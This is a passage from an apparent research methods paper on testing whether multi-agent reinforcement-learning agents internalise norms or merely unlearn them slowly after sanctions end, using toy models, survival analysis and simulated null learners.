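Compliance takes longer to fade when Δ is smaller. Under the rule for the toy agent that adjusts its probabilities, if each violation first brings a penalty of 35 and later a gain of 0.4, unlearning would take more than 80 times as long as the punished training. Koster and colleagues trained for about a billion steps. The rule describes a single adjustable number, so it doesn't predict how long a deep network would take, but it shows how a taboo with no purpose could outlast any practical experiment.

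When the agent has so little to gain from a violation, incidental features of the algorithm also matter more. Koster and colleagues use an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.003. For a toy agent that violates in 1 percent of its choices, this bonus pushes toward more violations as strongly as a Δ of about 0.014 would. That push is normally negligible, but it is the only systematic one left if the two berries are equally close. A slow rise in violations could then come from the bonus, without the agent having learned of any advantage in eating the berry.

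When an agent would gain little by breaking the norm, its continued compliance is also limited evidence, even if it does have a norm weight. An informed agent that refuses a gain of 0.4 has a norm weight of at least 0.4, which is a tenth of a berry. Refusing a gain of 10 would be much stronger evidence.

Koster and colleagues ran one test with no punisher present. They copied agents at 20 points in training, turned learning off, and placed each copy in an empty room with a single object for up to 30 steps. Over training, agents with two taboos came to avoid the harmless berry in this test as well as the poisonous one, so their avoidance did not depend on seeing another agent nearby. Because learning was off, the test could not show how long the avoidance would last.

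### Punishers that have not stopped

An experimenter may also remove the reward for punishing while leaving agents able to punish. In the berry experiment, this would mean cancelling the 35 points that an agent receives for hitting a violator. Punishers would then lose 20 points per hit, but they could learn this only when somebody breaks the taboo.

Suppose a dozen toy agents also punish one another, and each has learned that a hit is worth 15. With a learning rate of 0.1, a punisher's estimate drops below zero after six unrewarded hits. If every violation draws one hit, it takes 72 violations for all twelve agents to stop punishing, or about 240 choices per agent when each violates in 2.5 percent of its choices. Violations reliably go unpunished only after that, and the foragers then need roughly another 440 choices to unlearn the norm.

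If violations were ten times rarer, both periods would be ten times longer. In the extreme case, nobody violates the norm, so nobody punishes. The group appears to comply without enforcement, but the first agent to eat a forbidden berry would still receive the full penalty. The punishers don't learn because the foragers comply, and their continued readiness to punish keeps the foragers compliant.

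A large penalty can deter violations even when it is rarely enforced. When Δ is 0.4 and the penalty is 35, complying is the better choice if punishers catch more than about one violation in 90. An experimenter who watched 50 violations go unpunished could not be confident that deterrence had ended.

Removing the marks should work faster, because a violator would then look like any other agent, and populations learn early in training not to hit unmarked agents. Cancelling the penalty is even simpler, because the net gain then doesn't depend on what the punishers do.

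The agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' study always have an incentive to punish others, because they receive a built-in bonus for punishing whatever their classifiers predict the group will disapprove of. The classifiers learn from every punishment in the group. In Clean Up, the second of the two games, agents have to clear pollution so that apples will grow. They earn 1 point for an apple and 1 point for a punishment that matches their classifier's prediction, and they lose 2 points for a punishment that contradicts it.

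Vinitsky and colleagues froze the classifiers partway through training, at 50 million steps according to the main text, though the appendix lists 100 million for Allelopathic Harvest. Training then continued for hundreds of millions of steps. The frozen classifiers still predicted punishments fairly accurately, and the researchers take this to mean that the norm drifted little.

They also ran Clean Up ten times without freezing the classifier. The group's return spiked early and then fell. They offer two possible reasons but could not establish which was right. Agents quickly gave up free-riding, but some still hit cooperators by chance while exploring, so the classifier may have learned from these hits to recommend punishing cooperation. Alternatively, once punishment had suppressed a behavior, the classifier received no more examples of it and may have forgotten that the group disapproved,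 so the behavior could reappear.

Part of the stability in the main experiments was therefore built into the setup. A frozen classifier cannot unlearn the old norm, and the bonus keeps rewarding agents for punishing according to the classifier's output. If their punishing strayed from the old norm, training would push it back, and their punishments would push other agents toward compliance.

Freezing did not guarantee the result, because the agents kept learning and their policies could have changed. In Allelopathic Harvest, one run fell back into complete free-riding late in training, and a few others shifted slightly. But the sanctions never ended, so the experiment shows that a norm can last under permanent enforcement. Vinitsky and colleagues call the norms "seemingly stable" and say they cannot fully explain how their agents stabilize them. They do not claim that compliance would survive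 without punishment.

The unfrozen runs suggest that enforcement can decay on its own, which is another reason to continue a parallel run with sanctions in force during a removal probe. Cancelling the agents' bonus for punishing would not fully remove the sanction, because agents would still hit rivals over food. In Allelopathic Harvest, the total number of hits was about the same with and without the classifier. To remove the sanction, the experimenter would have to disable the beam's effects.

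### Controls

An experimenter can first measure the net gain from violating the norm by freezing the other agents after the sanction is switched off, making one agent violate the norm in some episodes and comply in others, and comparing its returns over whole episodes. Comparing immediate rewards is not enough, because poison and retaliation both act later. If violating does not raise the return, that is enough to explain the persistent compliance, and further controls can then identify why it does not.

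To test whether an agent's compliance is a best response to the others' compliance, the experimenter can replace the others with scripted agents that violate the norm and let the agent keep learning. In Allelopathic Harvest, the scripted agents would plant a different color. An agent that complied only because the others did should eventually switch to that color. If it does not, the others' compliance is no longer a reason for its own, and slow unlearning is the next explanation to test.

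If a norm may benefit the agent, the experimenter can remove the sanction in two sets of runs and remove the benefit in only one of them, for example by making the poisonous berry harmless. If agents avoid the berry for longer where it is still poisonous, the benefit is sustaining the avoidance. Populations that never had the sanction are a less reliable control. Koster and colleagues' populations without a taboo kept eating the poisonous berry, and an experimenter who looked only at them might wrongly conclude that avoiding it had no benefit.

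Testing for lingering enforcement requires a scripted violator, an agent that breaks the norm on a fixed schedule, because a compliant group produces no violations from which to estimate p. These scripted violations can teach the punishers that punishing is no longer rewarded, so it is best to measure on frozen copies of the group and discard them afterwards.

If agents gain too little by violating the taboo, the experimenter can make the forbidden berry more rewarding. The higher reward should be in place from the start of training, because agents that already avoid the berry will not learn about a later increase. In the earlier illustration, raising the reward for the harmless taboo berry from 4 points to 6 raises Δ from 0.4 to 2.4 and cuts the predicted lag from more than 80 times the length of training to about 14 times. A reward of 14 would cut it to between two and three times, but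 agents would then learn the taboo only if punishers caught more than about 30 percent of violations.

Training separate populations at several rewards would show whether compliance fades faster as the gain grows. In agents with fixed reward functions, faster fading would suggest that compliance lasts because a small gain makes unlearning slow. In agents that can acquire a norm weight, the result would be ambiguous, because a larger gain is also more likely to outweigh an internalized norm.

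## Reading the time course of decay

Suppose an experimenter tests the berry agents once, 5,000 updates after the sanctions end, and finds that they eat the forbidden berry in 2 percent of their choices. The experimenter cannot tell from this one measurement whether the rate has been 2 percent since the sanctions ended or is rising toward 90 percent.

The timing of a test can change its result completely. In Zarov and colleagues' public-goods game without punishment, contributions fell sharply between training steps 100 and 150, then later recovered in part. A curve from one game may not hold in another. In a stag hunt, the same model chose the stag less and less often after step 100.

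An experimenter who tests repeatedly can see whether compliance declines gradually, holds for a long time and then collapses, or settles at some level.

### A flat start

The toy agent that adjusts its probabilities loses compliance in a way that is easy to mistake for stability. The table shows this decay from a starting violation rate of 1 percent, with a step size of 0.01 and a gain of 1 from violating. Like all the toy figures, these are illustrative.

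| Updates since the sanctions ended | Violation rate | Choices per violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 2,500 | 1.3% | 76 |
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 51 |
| 7,500 | 3.6% | 28 |
| 10,000 | 16% | 6 |
| 12,500 | 92% | 1.1 |

If the experimenter records 100 choices at each test, the first three tests should yield about one, one and two violations. Chance alone easily produces differences that small, so the norm looks stable even though the agent is almost halfway to the point where it violates the norm in half its choices.

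The curve starts flat because the agent rarely tries the forbidden berry. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) uses "saturation" for a policy that puts most of its probability on inferior actions. The flat stretch can easily outlast an experiment. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, a badly initialized policy stayed on a plateau for about 8 million iterations, while an ordinary simulation ran for 300,000.

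The trend is visible much earlier in the right-hand column of the table, where the number of choices per violation falls by about 24 in each of the first three intervals. An agent with a norm weight of 3 would show the opposite trend, because violating is still worth 2 less to it than complying, so further training would make its violations rarer. To see either trend in time, the experimenter has to read the probabilities from the agent's policy, since counts of violations are too noisy. A falling probability of violation does not prove that the agent has a norm weight, because with three or more actions, the self-trapping that Mei and Osband describe can lower the probability at first in an agent without one.

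The toy Q-learner's violation rate stays the same until its preference reverses, so an experimenter can't predict the collapse from its choices alone. During the plateau, however, its estimate for the forbidden berry climbs from 2 to just above 4. An experimenter who also saves the estimates can use this rise to predict the collapse.

Averaging over runs can hide this shape. If many Q-learners collapse abruptly at different times, their average declines smoothly. The same problem arises with animals. In *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice*, nine mice that had learned to blink at a signal stopped once it no longer predicted anything, some gradually and others abruptly. Each run is therefore worth plotting separately before averaging.

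### Plateaus among learners that affect one another

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, found a much longer plateau with two Q-learners and no sanctions. The learners played a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earned each of them 3, mutual defection earned each 1, and a lone defector earned 5 while its partner got nothing. In one run, they began with cooperation probabilities of 90 and 70 percent and seemed to settle on mutual cooperation. Cooperation collapsed after about two million steps, and the learners eventually entered an indefinite cycle of rising and falling cooperation.

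Goll and colleagues call the plateau metastable, meaning that it lasts a long time but is not an equilibrium. As with the toy Q-learner, an estimate changes only when the learner takes that action, so a steady cooperator rarely corrects its estimate for defection. Earlier mathematical models assumed that learners update every action's value at every step, and predicted that the same learners would settle within a few hundred steps. The plateaus did not appear when Goll and colleagues set the starting estimates around 25, the highest value the game allows.

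A group's behavior may keep changing even when its average compliance holds steady. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) studies pairs of Q-learners that remember the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma and never stop exploring. These learners keep moving between cooperative and uncooperative pairs of strategies, so the paper measures the share of time they spend in each. If a norm experiment behaved this way, a group might violate the norm at one test and comply at the next, and "60 percent compliance" could mean that the group complied fully 60 percent of the time.

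### Loss of compliance as an event

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live after treatment, can also measure how long compliance lasts. The experimenter first defines the event that marks the end of compliance, such as the first test at which an agent in a berry experiment eats the forbidden berry in more than half of its opportunities. The experimenter should fix this definition before anyone looks at the curves, because a threshold picked afterward could be chosen to make compliance look longer or shorter.

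Some runs end before losing compliance. These runs are right-censored, meaning the experimenter knows that compliance lasted at least until the run ended, but not how much longer it would have lasted. The Kaplan–Meier method uses this partial information. At each time when one or more runs lose compliance, it multiplies the previous survival estimate by the share of runs still under observation that kept complying.

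Here is a made-up example with five runs.

| Updates after sanctions end | What happens | Runs observed until then | Estimated share still compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | One run loses compliance | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 6,000 | One compliant run ends early | 4 | 0.80 |
| 8,000 | One run loses compliance | 3 | 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53 |
| 10,000 | One run loses compliance | 2 | 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27 |
| 12,000 | The last run ends, still compliant | 1 | 0.27 |

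The run that ended at 6,000 counts as a survivor until then and drops out of the calculation afterwards. This works if the run ended for an unrelated reason, such as a computer crash. If the experimenter stopped it because it looked stable, the remaining runs would no longer be representative and the estimate would be biased.

The hazard is the risk that a run loses compliance at a given moment if it has complied up to then. In the example it is 1 in 5 at 4,000 updates, 1 in 3 at 8,000 and 1 in 2 at 10,000. In continuous time, as *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* sets out, a hazard h(t) determines the survival curve:

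S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

The shape of the hazard gives some evidence about the cause. A Q-learner that needs eleven unpunished bites to reverse its preference cannot lose compliance in its first ten choices, so its hazard starts at zero and rises. Its lag averages 440 choices, with a standard deviation of about 130. If one unpunished bite is enough, the hazard is a constant 2.5 percent per choice. A falling hazard could mean that compliance becomes more secure with time, but it also appears when a few runs are more fragile than the rest and fail early.

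Restricted mean survival time is the average time until the event, counting no run beyond a chosen horizon. It equals the area under the survival curve up to that horizon. For the five runs and a horizon of 12,000 updates, the area is

4,000 × 1 + 4,000 × 0.80 + 2,000 × 0.53 + 2,000 × 0.27 ≈ 8,800.

Discarding the two censored runs would give an average of about 7,300, and treating them as failures at the moment they ended would give 8,000. Both averages are too low because they ignore the compliance those runs might have shown had they continued.

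Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend considering the measure for clinical trials, which usually compare groups by the ratio of their hazards. A single ratio assumes that one group's hazard is always the same multiple of the other's. This assumption fails badly for the toy agents, because neither group has much hazard before its own collapse. A group that starts with a violation rate of 1 percent loses compliance at about 10,800 updates, and a group that starts at 0.5 percent loses it at about 21,000. Their restricted means differ by about 10,000 updates with a horizon of 30,000 but are identical with a horizon of 10,000, so the experimenter should report the horizon along with the result.

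### When no run fails

Suppose that agents keep complying until the horizon in all of 20 independent runs. If each run had a probability q of losing compliance by then, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − q)²⁰, which drops to 5 percent when q is about 0.14. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability is therefore still about 14 percent. With 60 runs and no failures, it would be about 5 percent.

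More runs do not show what happens after the horizon. If 20 copies of the probability-adjusting toy agent stopped at 8,000 updates, none would have lost compliance, and each would be violating the norm in about 4 percent of its choices. If training continued, the violation rate would pass one half in all 20 before 11,000 updates. Running a thousand copies to 8,000 updates would make the margin of error much narrower but give the same false impression of stability.

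### Cooperation lost while it still paid

Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) apply survival analysis to multi-agent learning in *After Cooperation Is Learned*. They separate discovering cooperation from maintaining it, and ask how long agents that already cooperate keep cooperating as training continues.

Their main experiment used MinEx, a repeated game in which two agents produce and exchange goods. Each agent is better at producing one of the two goods, so both do well if they specialize and trade. All runs began with exactly the same cooperative policy, which the researchers checked before any further training. They then trained it in three ways:

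- In the shared-critic arm, the network that chooses actions shares its lower layers with a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's errors change the shared layers.
- In the blocked-critic arm, the same critic keeps learning, but its errors cannot change the shared layers directly.
- In the critic-free arm, the agent learns from the actual returns of whole episodes.

The researchers tested frozen copies at regular intervals. They counted cooperation as lost at the fifth failed test in a row, and right-censored runs that reached 196,608 environment steps without losing it. They also multiplied all training rewards by a constant between 0.25 and 4. This leaves every best response the same, so it does not change the incentives.

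The table gives the number of runs, out of 60, that lost cooperation.

| Rewards multiplied by | Shared critic | Blocked critic | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 |

In the shared-critic arm, restricted mean survival time fell from 99 percent of the horizon at the smallest reward scale to 43 percent at the largest. Larger rewards produce larger errors in the critic's predictions. In a check of single updates, the critic's effect on the shared layers was almost 40 times as strong at scale 4 as at scale 0.25, while the effect of learning to act stayed about the same.

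Testing only at the end of training would have miscounted the runs that lost cooperation. At scale 4, all 60 shared-critic runs lost cooperation at some point, but three of them passed the final test. At scale 0.5, seven runs failed the final test, although only one had ever failed five tests in a row.

In the second game, CleanUp-lite, agents in a small world have to clean a river to keep apples growing. In the main experiment, only the shared-critic arm at scale 4 lost cooperation in this game, in 11 of 20 runs. Eighteen of those 20 runs failed at least one test, so counting a run as lost at its first failure would have given 18 losses instead of 11.

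The optimizer, which uses errors to update the weights, mattered as much as the critic. The MinEx results came from training with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and with a cap on the size of the gradient. When Hao and colleagues used plain gradient descent without a cap, none of 225 pilot runs lost cooperation, although the weights kept changing. The main CleanUp-lite experiment used plain gradient descent. When capped Adam was used instead, all 300 runs lost cooperation, including every run without a critic. A shared critic is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the loss of cooperation.

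Hao and colleagues did not remove any sanction. Cooperation in MinEx also remained incentive-compatible throughout, because an agent that broke off the exchange would gain once and then lose more from its partner's response. A narrow margin between that gain and loss does not explain the failures. Across all reward scales, 60 of 100 shared-critic runs failed in the setting with the widest margin, compared with 45 of 100 in the one with the narrowest. The study therefore shows that the persistence of cooperation depends on the optimizer, but it does not show how norms decay once punishment stops. Hao and colleagues make no claim about internalization, and they explicitly reject the inference that a censored run would stay stable forever.

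The result means that when compliance drops after sanctions are removed, the cause may be that the optimizer damaged a policy that was still worth following, rather than that agents learned that violations earn more reward. Parallel runs with the sanctions still in force can reveal such damage, because compliance would decline in them too.

### Changing the learning rate, exploration and training length

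If compliance lasts only because the learner is slow, its duration should depend on the settings that control how fast the learner gathers and uses evidence. An experimenter can test this by changing those settings and measuring how long compliance lasts. The toy agents, neither of which has a norm weight, behave as follows.

| Change | Lag of the probability-adjusting agent | Lag of the Q-learner |
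|---|---|---|
| None | 10,800 updates | 440 choices |
| Learning rate doubled after the switch-off | 5,400 | 200 |
| Learning rate halved after the switch-off | 21,600 | 880 |
| Exploration doubled after the switch-off | No separate setting | 220 |
| Punished training doubled | 21,600 | 440 |

The last entry does not change because the Q-learner's estimate had already reached 2, and more punishment could not lower it. A lag that stays the same when one setting changes is therefore weak evidence against slow unlearning.

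An agent with a norm weight of 3, by contrast, has nothing to unlearn, so it should keep complying at any learning rate. With more exploration it should eat more forbidden berries by accident, but the rate should stay constant over time, and a frozen copy tested without exploration should still comply.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyzes Q-learners and supports the expected effect of the learning rate. It tracks the gap between a learner's estimates for cooperating and defecting, and measures time as the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. While the learner prefers to cooperate, it defects only when it explores. The analysis gives the expected time until the gap closes.

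Proportional scaling holds when experience steadily pushes the estimates toward a reversal. If the estimates are accurate and only a run of bad luck can reverse them, halving the learning rate can make the wait far more than twice as long. This is because chance errors are less likely to add up when each step is smaller. In Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, some pairs of learners had not settled into stable proportions of cooperation and defection after 200 million rounds. The exploration rate needed for pairs to settle in that time was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate.

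The experimenter should change the learning rate only after the sanctions end, starting from the same saved state. If the rate is doubled for the whole experiment and the number of punished updates stays the same, the probability-adjusting agent learns to comply more thoroughly, which exactly cancels the faster unlearning. Its lag remains twice the length of the punished training, so the experimenter would see no effect from the learning rate and might wrongly rule out slow unlearning.

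Changing how much agents explore can change which behavior is most rewarding, as well as how fast they discover it. Meylahn and Schäfer derive a rule of thumb for how much learners must value future rewards to cooperate more often than they defect. In a prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 1 for a lone defector, 0.8 each for mutual cooperation, 0.1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator, learners need a discount factor of at least about 0.44 if they explore 1 percent of the time, and about 0.71 if they explore 20 percent. Learners with a discount factor of 0.6 should therefore mostly cooperate at the low exploration rate and mostly defect at the high one. The rule is heuristic, but it predicted the outcome of their simulations well. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) likewise finds that exploration can change how many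 stable outcomes a game has and how cooperative they are. If more exploration ends compliance in a group, the agents may have moved to a different equilibrium instead of unlearning the norm faster.

Changing the learning rate can also have side effects. Hao and colleagues' results show that changes in how a network updates can destroy cooperation that is still rewarded, so a large increase in the rate might end compliance by making training unstable. Modest increases and decreases are safer, and each should change the lag by about the expected factor. If no formula gives that factor, simulating a learner with no norm weight can provide it.

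If compliance never ends, the agents may have a stable preference, but it is also possible that violating the norm does not increase their reward, or that the lag is too long for the experiment. Speeding up a lag of 100 million updates tenfold still leaves 10 million. A lag that responds to the settings is also ambiguous in agents that learn what to value. If Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent kept training its internal reward after the caregiver left, it would presumably lose a real norm weight, at a pace set by that reward's own learning rate. This cannot happen in agents with fixed reward functions.

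### Relearning after compliance has gone

An agent that has stopped complying may still retain something from its training under sanctions. One way to test this is to restore the sanctions and measure how quickly it learns to comply again. Psychologists use the term "savings" for faster learning the second time. In *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice*, the mice's response rate fell below 5 percent within three sessions without the outcome they had learned to expect. When the outcome returned, they relearned the response faster than they had first learned it.

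*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) shows how carefully such a comparison has to be made. Zhou taught a small language model invented facts, then trained it on other material until it had partly forgotten them. For a comparison set of facts, the model had seen the names and possible answers equally often, but never correctly paired. It had also been taught a third set with wrong answers. The model relearned the correctly taught facts faster than it learned the comparison set, while the wrongly taught facts had no such advantage. Restoring a fact took about 18 percent fewer updates than teaching one the model had never seen.

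A berry experiment could use similar histories. One group of agents would train under a taboo on red berries, a second under a taboo on blue berries, and a third among the same berries with no taboo. The experimenter would let compliance fade and then punish eating red berries in all three groups. If only the agents with the old red taboo learned to avoid them unusually fast, general practice at obeying taboos could not explain their advantage.

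The groups also need to start from similar levels, which is difficult to arrange. In Zhou's main comparison, the correctly taught facts still had an advantage before relearning began, although the savings remained after a statistical adjustment for it. Another training procedure nearly removed the advantage, but only by damaging the model so badly that its answers were at chance. The toy Q-learner shows why a remaining advantage matters. Right after its preference reverses, its estimate for the forbidden berry is about 4.06, and one punished bite brings it back below 4. An untrained agent with an estimate of 5 needs four punished bites. If the first agent eats another 30 unpunished berries before the sanctions return, it also needs four, so it no longer shows any savings.

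Savings therefore show that some effect of the earlier training remains, but not that the agent values the norm. They can come from an outdated estimate or from a network layer that still distinguishes red berries from others. Zhou does not claim to identify how the model stored what it retained. A norm weight too small to prevent violations could also speed up relearning. With a norm weight of 0.5, a fully informed toy agent eats the forbidden berry when nobody punishes it, but stops after two punished bites. The agent with the outdated estimate of 4.06 and no norm weight stops after one, so one cannot tell from relearning speed alone which of them has internalized anything.

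### Compliance that returns by itself

Psychologists call the fading of a learned response "extinction" when it happens because the outcome that supported the response has stopped. The Rescorla–Wagner model, an influential early theory whose learning rule has the same form as the toy Q-learner's, treats extinction as unlearning. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers now widely reject the idea that extinction erases the original learning, because extinguished responses can return. They may return after a delay (spontaneous recovery), after the animal experiences the unpleasant outcome again without the cue that used to predict it (reinstatement), or when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned the response (renewal).

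*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment in which rats showed more fear the longer they waited after extinction, over a range of 0 to 14 days. The effect is less reliable in people. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* includes one study that found substantially more fear after a week than on the same day, and others that found no clear return after 48 hours. In *Behavioral and neural bases of extinction learning in Hermissenda*, sea slugs showed no recovery in tests up to 72 hours after training. The researchers concluded that extinction had severely weakened or possibly erased the memory, but acknowledged that a lack of recovery can also mean that a memory is undetectable.

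Waiting has no such effect on a stored program, because its weights do not change while it is switched off. An experimenter could instead train the agents on unrelated tasks after compliance has faded and then test them again. To test for renewal, the experimenter could let them unlearn the taboo on a new map and then return them to the map where they were punished. If they avoid red berries there, their unlearning was tied to the new map. To test for reinstatement, the experimenter could apply a few penalties unrelated to berries and see whether the agents start avoiding red ones again.

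Any of these results would show that the agents had retained the old learning despite their current behavior, but not that they had internalized the norm. The revised Rescorla–Wagner model reproduces spontaneous recovery by letting inhibition learned during extinction decay over time, so a learner can show the effect with learned associations alone. An agent with no norm weight could return to compliance because it still associates violations with punishment. Conversely, an agent whose norm weight exceeds the gain from violating may never show savings or spontaneous recovery, since both tests begin only after compliance has been lost.

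## Comparing agents with a simulated learner that holds no norm

Suppose the berry agents still avoid red berries 20,000 updates after the sanctions ended. To judge whether that is surprisingly long, an experimenter can measure how long the same kind of learner would avoid them without a norm. This requires a matched null learner, a simulated copy with the same algorithm, settings and history but a norm weight of zero, which goes through the same sanctions and their removal. If the real agents comply for longer than the copy does, slow unlearning alone doesn't explain their compliance.

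The comparison is useful only for agents that could have acquired a norm weight. For an agent with a fixed reward function, the null is another run of the same program, and any difference comes from chance. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent is a better candidate, and its null is the same agent without the learned internal reward. For an agent built on a large language model, it is unclear how anyone could remove the norms it learned from human text and leave everything else intact, so its null would be an approximation.

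### What has to match

The simulated learner needs the same learning algorithm as the agents, including details such as the entropy bonus and clipping, and the same schedule of sanctions, exploration and step sizes. It also has to start the unpunished phase with the same violation rate ε, replay buffer and optimizer state.

The optimizer's saved state can affect how fast a learner changes, and it is easy to overlook. Adam keeps a running record of how large recent gradients have been and divides each new step by it, so its steps can stay close to the nominal step size even when the gradient is tiny. The toy agent that adjusts its probabilities starts at θ = −4.6 when ε is 1 percent. With plain gradient steps and a step size of 0.01, it needs about 10,800 updates to reach θ = 0, where it violates the norm half the time. If every step were exactly 0.01, it would need 460. Two learners with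 the same published step size can therefore differ more than twentyfold in the number of updates they need, and a learner's speed can also depend on whether it resumes training with its earlier gradient record or an empty one.

The simulated learner needs the same partners as the real agent because those partners may still punish violations. If they punish 30 percent of violations with a penalty of 3, a violation lowers the agent's reward by 0.9 on average, which has the same effect on its choices as a norm weight of 0.9. A simulated learner trained with partners that don't punish would stop following the norm sooner, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the real agent has a norm weight. The simulated learner should interact with live copies of the partners, restored from the same saved state, because a recording of their moves wouldn't respond to what the learner does.

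A null learner cannot always match the real agent in both ε and history. Suppose a toy agent has a norm weight of 0.9 from the start of training. Under sanctions, it loses 2.9 instead of 2 when it violates the norm, so after the 5,400 punished updates that bring a null learner to a violation rate of 1 percent, this agent is at about 0.7 percent. A null with the same history starts unlearning from 1 percent and takes 10,800 updates, while one that starts from 0.7 percent takes 15,700. The experimenter can compare the agent with both. The comparison with the same-history null shows how much longer compliance lasts because of the norm weight's total effect, including its effect during training. The comparison with the same-ε null isolates the norm weight's effect after the switch-off. To make this second null, the experimenter copies the real agent at the switch-off and disables whatever might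 hold the norm.

The null also has to run many times, because the lag varies by chance. The toy Q-learner's lag averages 440 choices, but roughly one run in nine would still comply after 600. If a real agent complies for longer than all of 99 null runs, the result is fairly convincing, because another null learner would be equally likely to finish in any of the 100 places and so would come last 1 percent of the time. Each null run has to continue until the learner stops complying. If most null runs are still complying when the experiment ends, it was too short for this comparison.

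### Why the null has to be simulated

Taking the null learner's lag from the decay formula would be much quicker. Baumann and colleagues' learners look ideal for this, because each has a single parameter and the paper gives a simple gradient rule for updating it.

But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learners stopped cooperating much sooner than the roughly 16,000 episodes that the formula predicts for their stated step size of 0.01. The formula predicts mutual cooperation 98.3 percent of the time 4,000 episodes after the switch-off, but the reported figure is 0.48 percent.

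The gap also appears without a switch-off, in learners that never had an incentive-setter. These learners went from cooperating 25 percent of the time to a mutual cooperation rate of 0.004 percent, which implies that each cooperated in about 0.6 percent of episodes. By the formula, this should also take about 16,000 episodes, but it took 4,000. Something made these learners about four times as fast as the published rule predicts in both phases.

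In the public code, *Planning_Agent.py* defines the incentive-setter and trains it with Adam, although the paper gives a plain gradient rule. If the learners also used Adam, that might explain how fast they changed. But in the simplest case, where θ moves by 0.01 in every episode, a learner's probability of cooperating after 4,000 episodes without an incentive-setter would be far below the 0.6 percent that the results imply. Adam could behave differently with noisy, sampled gradients.

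Another clue is in *main.py*, which runs the ten-player version of the experiment and comes from a separate repository. It updates the learners from sampled actions and rewards after every move, then calls a further learning routine at the end of each episode. If the two-player code does the same, and if that routine also changes the policy, the learners would move faster than the formula assumes. The learners' update rule is in a third file, *Agents.py*. Because the paper and the other two files don't explain the factor of four, running the original learner code would be a better way to get a null for these learners than reconstructing the code from the paper.

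Correcting the formula with a factor of four isn't a good substitute for the simulation. If the experimenter calibrates the speed on the runs without an incentive-setter, the formula predicts that each learner's probability of cooperating reaches one half almost exactly 4,000 episodes after the switch-off, which gives a mutual cooperation rate of about 25 percent. But the curve is steepest there, so rounding in the published figures alone allows any rate from under 1 percent to over 70 percent.

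These learners unlearned faster than the formula predicted, so nobody would mistake them for agents with a norm. If a learner unlearned more slowly than predicted, the same kind of error in the formula would make it look as if the learner had internalized a norm.

The expected lag also depends on details of the training phase. In the standard version of Baumann and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation reached 98.7 percent. It reached 91.4 percent when the incentive-setter could only move reward from one learner to the other, and 61.3 percent, with wide variation between runs, when the incentive-setter had to estimate values from samples. If both learners were equally cooperative, the formula would give lags of about 16,000 episodes in the standard version and 2,800 and 600 in the other two. The code for the ten-player game also discards and repeats any run whose final cooperation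 rate is not a valid number, and a null simulation would have to follow the same rule.

More complex games may have no formula to correct. Baumann also trained learners for 250,000 episodes in a game about collecting colored coins, where cooperation is spread over many moves and no single parameter controls it.

### Adding a norm weight

The null gives the lag for w = 0. To estimate how large a norm weight the real agents have, the experimenter can give the simulated learner a norm weight and adjust it until the simulation matches the data. In the toy model, an agent with norm weight w learns from a gain of Δ − w instead of Δ, so the decay formula becomes

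T = K / (η(Δ − w)),

where K depends only on ε and is about 108 when ε is 1 percent. If w exceeds Δ, violations become rarer and compliance never ends.

A single experiment cannot identify w, because the formula contains only the product η(Δ − w). When Δ is 1, an agent with w = 0.9 and a step size η of 0.01 has a product of 0.001, and so does an agent with w = 0 and a step size of 0.001. Their violation rates follow the same curve, so collecting more data from this experiment would not help tell them apart.

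A larger gain distinguishes the agents. The table shows how many updates each agent takes to go from violating the norm 1 percent of the time to violating it half the time. Like the other toy results, these numbers are illustrations.

| Agent | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm weight 0.9, step size 0.01 | 108,000 | 9,800 |
| No norm weight, step size 0.001 | 108,000 | 54,000 |
| No norm weight, step size 0.01 | 10,800 | 5,400 |

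Doubling Δ from 1 to 2 makes an agent with no norm weight lose compliance twice as fast, whatever its step size. The agent with w = 0.9 loses compliance eleven times as fast, because the part of the gain that its norm weight doesn't cancel rises from 0.1 to 1.1.

### Varying the gain from violating

This suggests testing with several values of the gain, Δ. In the toy model, plotting the speed of decay, 1/T, against Δ gives a straight line whose slope reflects the learning rate and which reaches zero at Δ = w. Compliance holds below that point and gives way above it.

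The experimenter can estimate w from the lags at two larger gains. Finding it by trial would be slow because the lag grows without limit as Δ approaches w. At Δ = 0.95, the agent with w = 0.9 would take more than 200,000 updates. Its lags at gains of 2 and 3 are about 9,800 and 5,200 updates, and a line through the two speeds (the reciprocals of the lags) reaches zero at a gain of about 0.9.

Changing the reward for the forbidden berry would normally change the training too, because the same sanction deters agents less when the berry is more rewarding. The experimenter can avoid this by raising the sanction by as much as the reward.

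| Reward for the forbidden berry | Sanction | Forbidden minus permitted, with sanctions | Δ after they end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | −2 | 3 |

A model-free agent that receives only the net reward has the same experience in all three versions until the sanctions end, so its ε at that point is the same in each. The design assumes that a larger sanction doesn't itself change the norm weight. To check this, the experimenter can also take one group of agents trained with the original sanction and raise the reward only when the sanctions end.

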